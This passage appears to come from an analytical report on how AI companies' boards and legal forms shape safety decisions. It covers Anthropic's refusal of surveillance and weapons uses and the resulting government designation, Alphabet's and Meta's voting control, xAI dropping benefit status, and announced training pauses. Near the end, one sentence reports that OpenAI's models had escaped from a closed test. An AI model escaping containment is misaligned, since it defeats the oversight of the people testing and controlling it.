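The clearest case of an AI company being penalized for a limit it set involves Anthropic's restrictions on how customers may use its models. Anthropic refused to give the US government blanket permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump announced an order barring the whole federal government from using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

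Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, but in September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the two courts were considering parallel designations under different laws.

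Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Any such harm was small compared with the company's growth. Most of the first half of 2026 came after Trump's order, and Anthropic's revenue for that half was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. The case therefore shows that Anthropic would accept a serious fight with its own government, but not that it would accept a large loss of revenue.

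It is not known whether Anthropic's board voted on the refusal or whether its trustees gave advice. The directors evidently did not reverse it, which suggests they at least tolerated it. The limit also did not depend on a disputed forecast of catastrophe, since people can object to mass surveillance without estimating any probability.

The appeals court's reasoning could matter more to boards than the lost contracts. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A board's power to restrict a model or withdraw it after a warning is the same kind of ability. Directors of a company that depended on military customers might have to consider whether using that power would drive those customers away.

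### Alphabet and Google DeepMind

Alphabet's directors have no special duty about AI safety. When Google went public in 2004, its prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but the words were not legally binding, according to ABC News. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2024 through shares with ten votes each.

Google DeepMind has its own safety bodies, made up of managers and researchers. Its AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from advanced AI, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products more generally. Under the February 2025 version of the laboratory's *Frontier Safety Framework*, bodies such as these approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The framework gives Alphabet's directors no role in that decision. They could demand one, but a warning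 would have to pass through the laboratory and Google's management before it reached them.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of negotiations with DeepMind's leaders, who wanted more independence through a separate legal structure because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. If they had succeeded, three of the leading laboratories might now have boards bound to a mission.

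Stockholders have tried to give Alphabet's board a more definite role. One proposal at the 2024 annual meeting was to write oversight of AI explicitly into the charter of the board's audit and compliance committee. The board opposed it, and it received about 7% of the votes. Another proposal, for a report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI, received about 18%. If the founders voted all their shares against that report, at least a third of the other votes cast were in favour. Neither proposal was specifically about catastrophic risk, but outside investors were evidently more willing to ask for information than to change the board's duties.

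### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and held about 61% of its votes in 2024. That year Meta's stockholders voted on a similar proposal about misinformation from generative AI. The board recommended rejecting it, and it received about 17%. If Zuckerberg voted against it, the remaining votes made up at most 39% of the total, so support among other stockholders was at least

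17% ÷ 39% = 44%.

The proposal would have failed even if every other stockholder had supported it. Meta's directors can still disagree with Zuckerberg, and they have the same oversight duty as Boeing's. But he can replace them at the next annual meeting, and probably would if they halted a model against his wishes.

Meta's written policy is no weaker than those of companies with a public mission. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold and could not be made safer, and not to release one at the high threshold until it had reduced the risk. Those promises sound firmer than Anthropic's current commitment to weigh risks against benefits. A company with any legal form can adopt strict wording, and Meta's management can also revise its policy.

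### What became of xAI's public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed the company had dropped this status by 9 May 2024. xAI did not announce the change, so the public learned of it more than a year later. When xAI dropped the status, Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own public mission.

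The episode shows that the status does little to restrain people who can vote to remove it. OpenAI cannot change its mission without the Foundation's consent, and Anthropic's trustees could replace directors who supported such a change. At xAI, nobody outside the company appears to have had the right to object.

There is little sign that giving up the status changed how xAI behaved. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on safety tests and published one the following month. Critics blamed the company's attitude to safety, but OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit, had released GPT-4.1 that April and published no such report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

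### Have mission-bound boards behaved differently?

The table compares the five companies on the decisions that outsiders can see.

| Company | Who can choose most directors | Special duty | Leader's response to Amodei's proposal | Training pause announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit Foundation | Mission only, on safety issues | Favourable | Two |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Balancing duty of a PBC | Made the proposal | None |
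| Alphabet | Page and Brin | None | Favourable | None |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | None | None reported by Huamani | None |
| SpaceXAI | Musk, through SpaceX | None | Favourable | None |

OpenAI, which has a mission-bound board, announced both pauses. Supporters of such boards would hope to see this, but a company picked at random from the five would be OpenAI or Anthropic, the two with mission-bound boards, 40% of the time. OpenAI was also the company whose models had escaped from a closed test.

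Mission-bound companies have also differed from each other on military work. Anthropic kept its limits and fought the government over them. OpenAI, then controlled by a nonprofit, dropped a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. Google moved in the same direction in February 2025, when it removed from its principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

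The founders' beliefs could explain much of the remaining difference. Anthropic's founders were worried about catastrophic risk before they designed the trust, and they might have refused the Pentagon's terms under any legal form. DeepMind's founders had similar worries and sought a similar structure but did not get it. The best comparison would be a company that changed its form while keeping its leader. xAI did this when it gave up its status, but that was within about six months of releasing its first model, so there is almost no earlier behaviour to compare.

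Alphabet and Meta pay for much of their AI from advertising profits, so their boards could delay a model without endangering the company. Directors at Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom to consider the public, so they may find a pause easier to justify. They may also find it harder to afford, because their companies rely on outside investors and on revenue from the models themselves. If the legal and financial effects are about equally strong, the companies would behave alike even though the form of the board mattered a good deal.

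Voting control is harder to separate from legal form. Founders or a single chief executive dominate the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and Anthropic's founders control its general vote. A founder with that much control can protect a pause from impatient investors or overrule a board that wants one. The structures at OpenAI and Anthropic are supposed to make a difference when directors or trustees want to stop and the chief executive does not. No such disagreement over a model has become public at any of the five companies.
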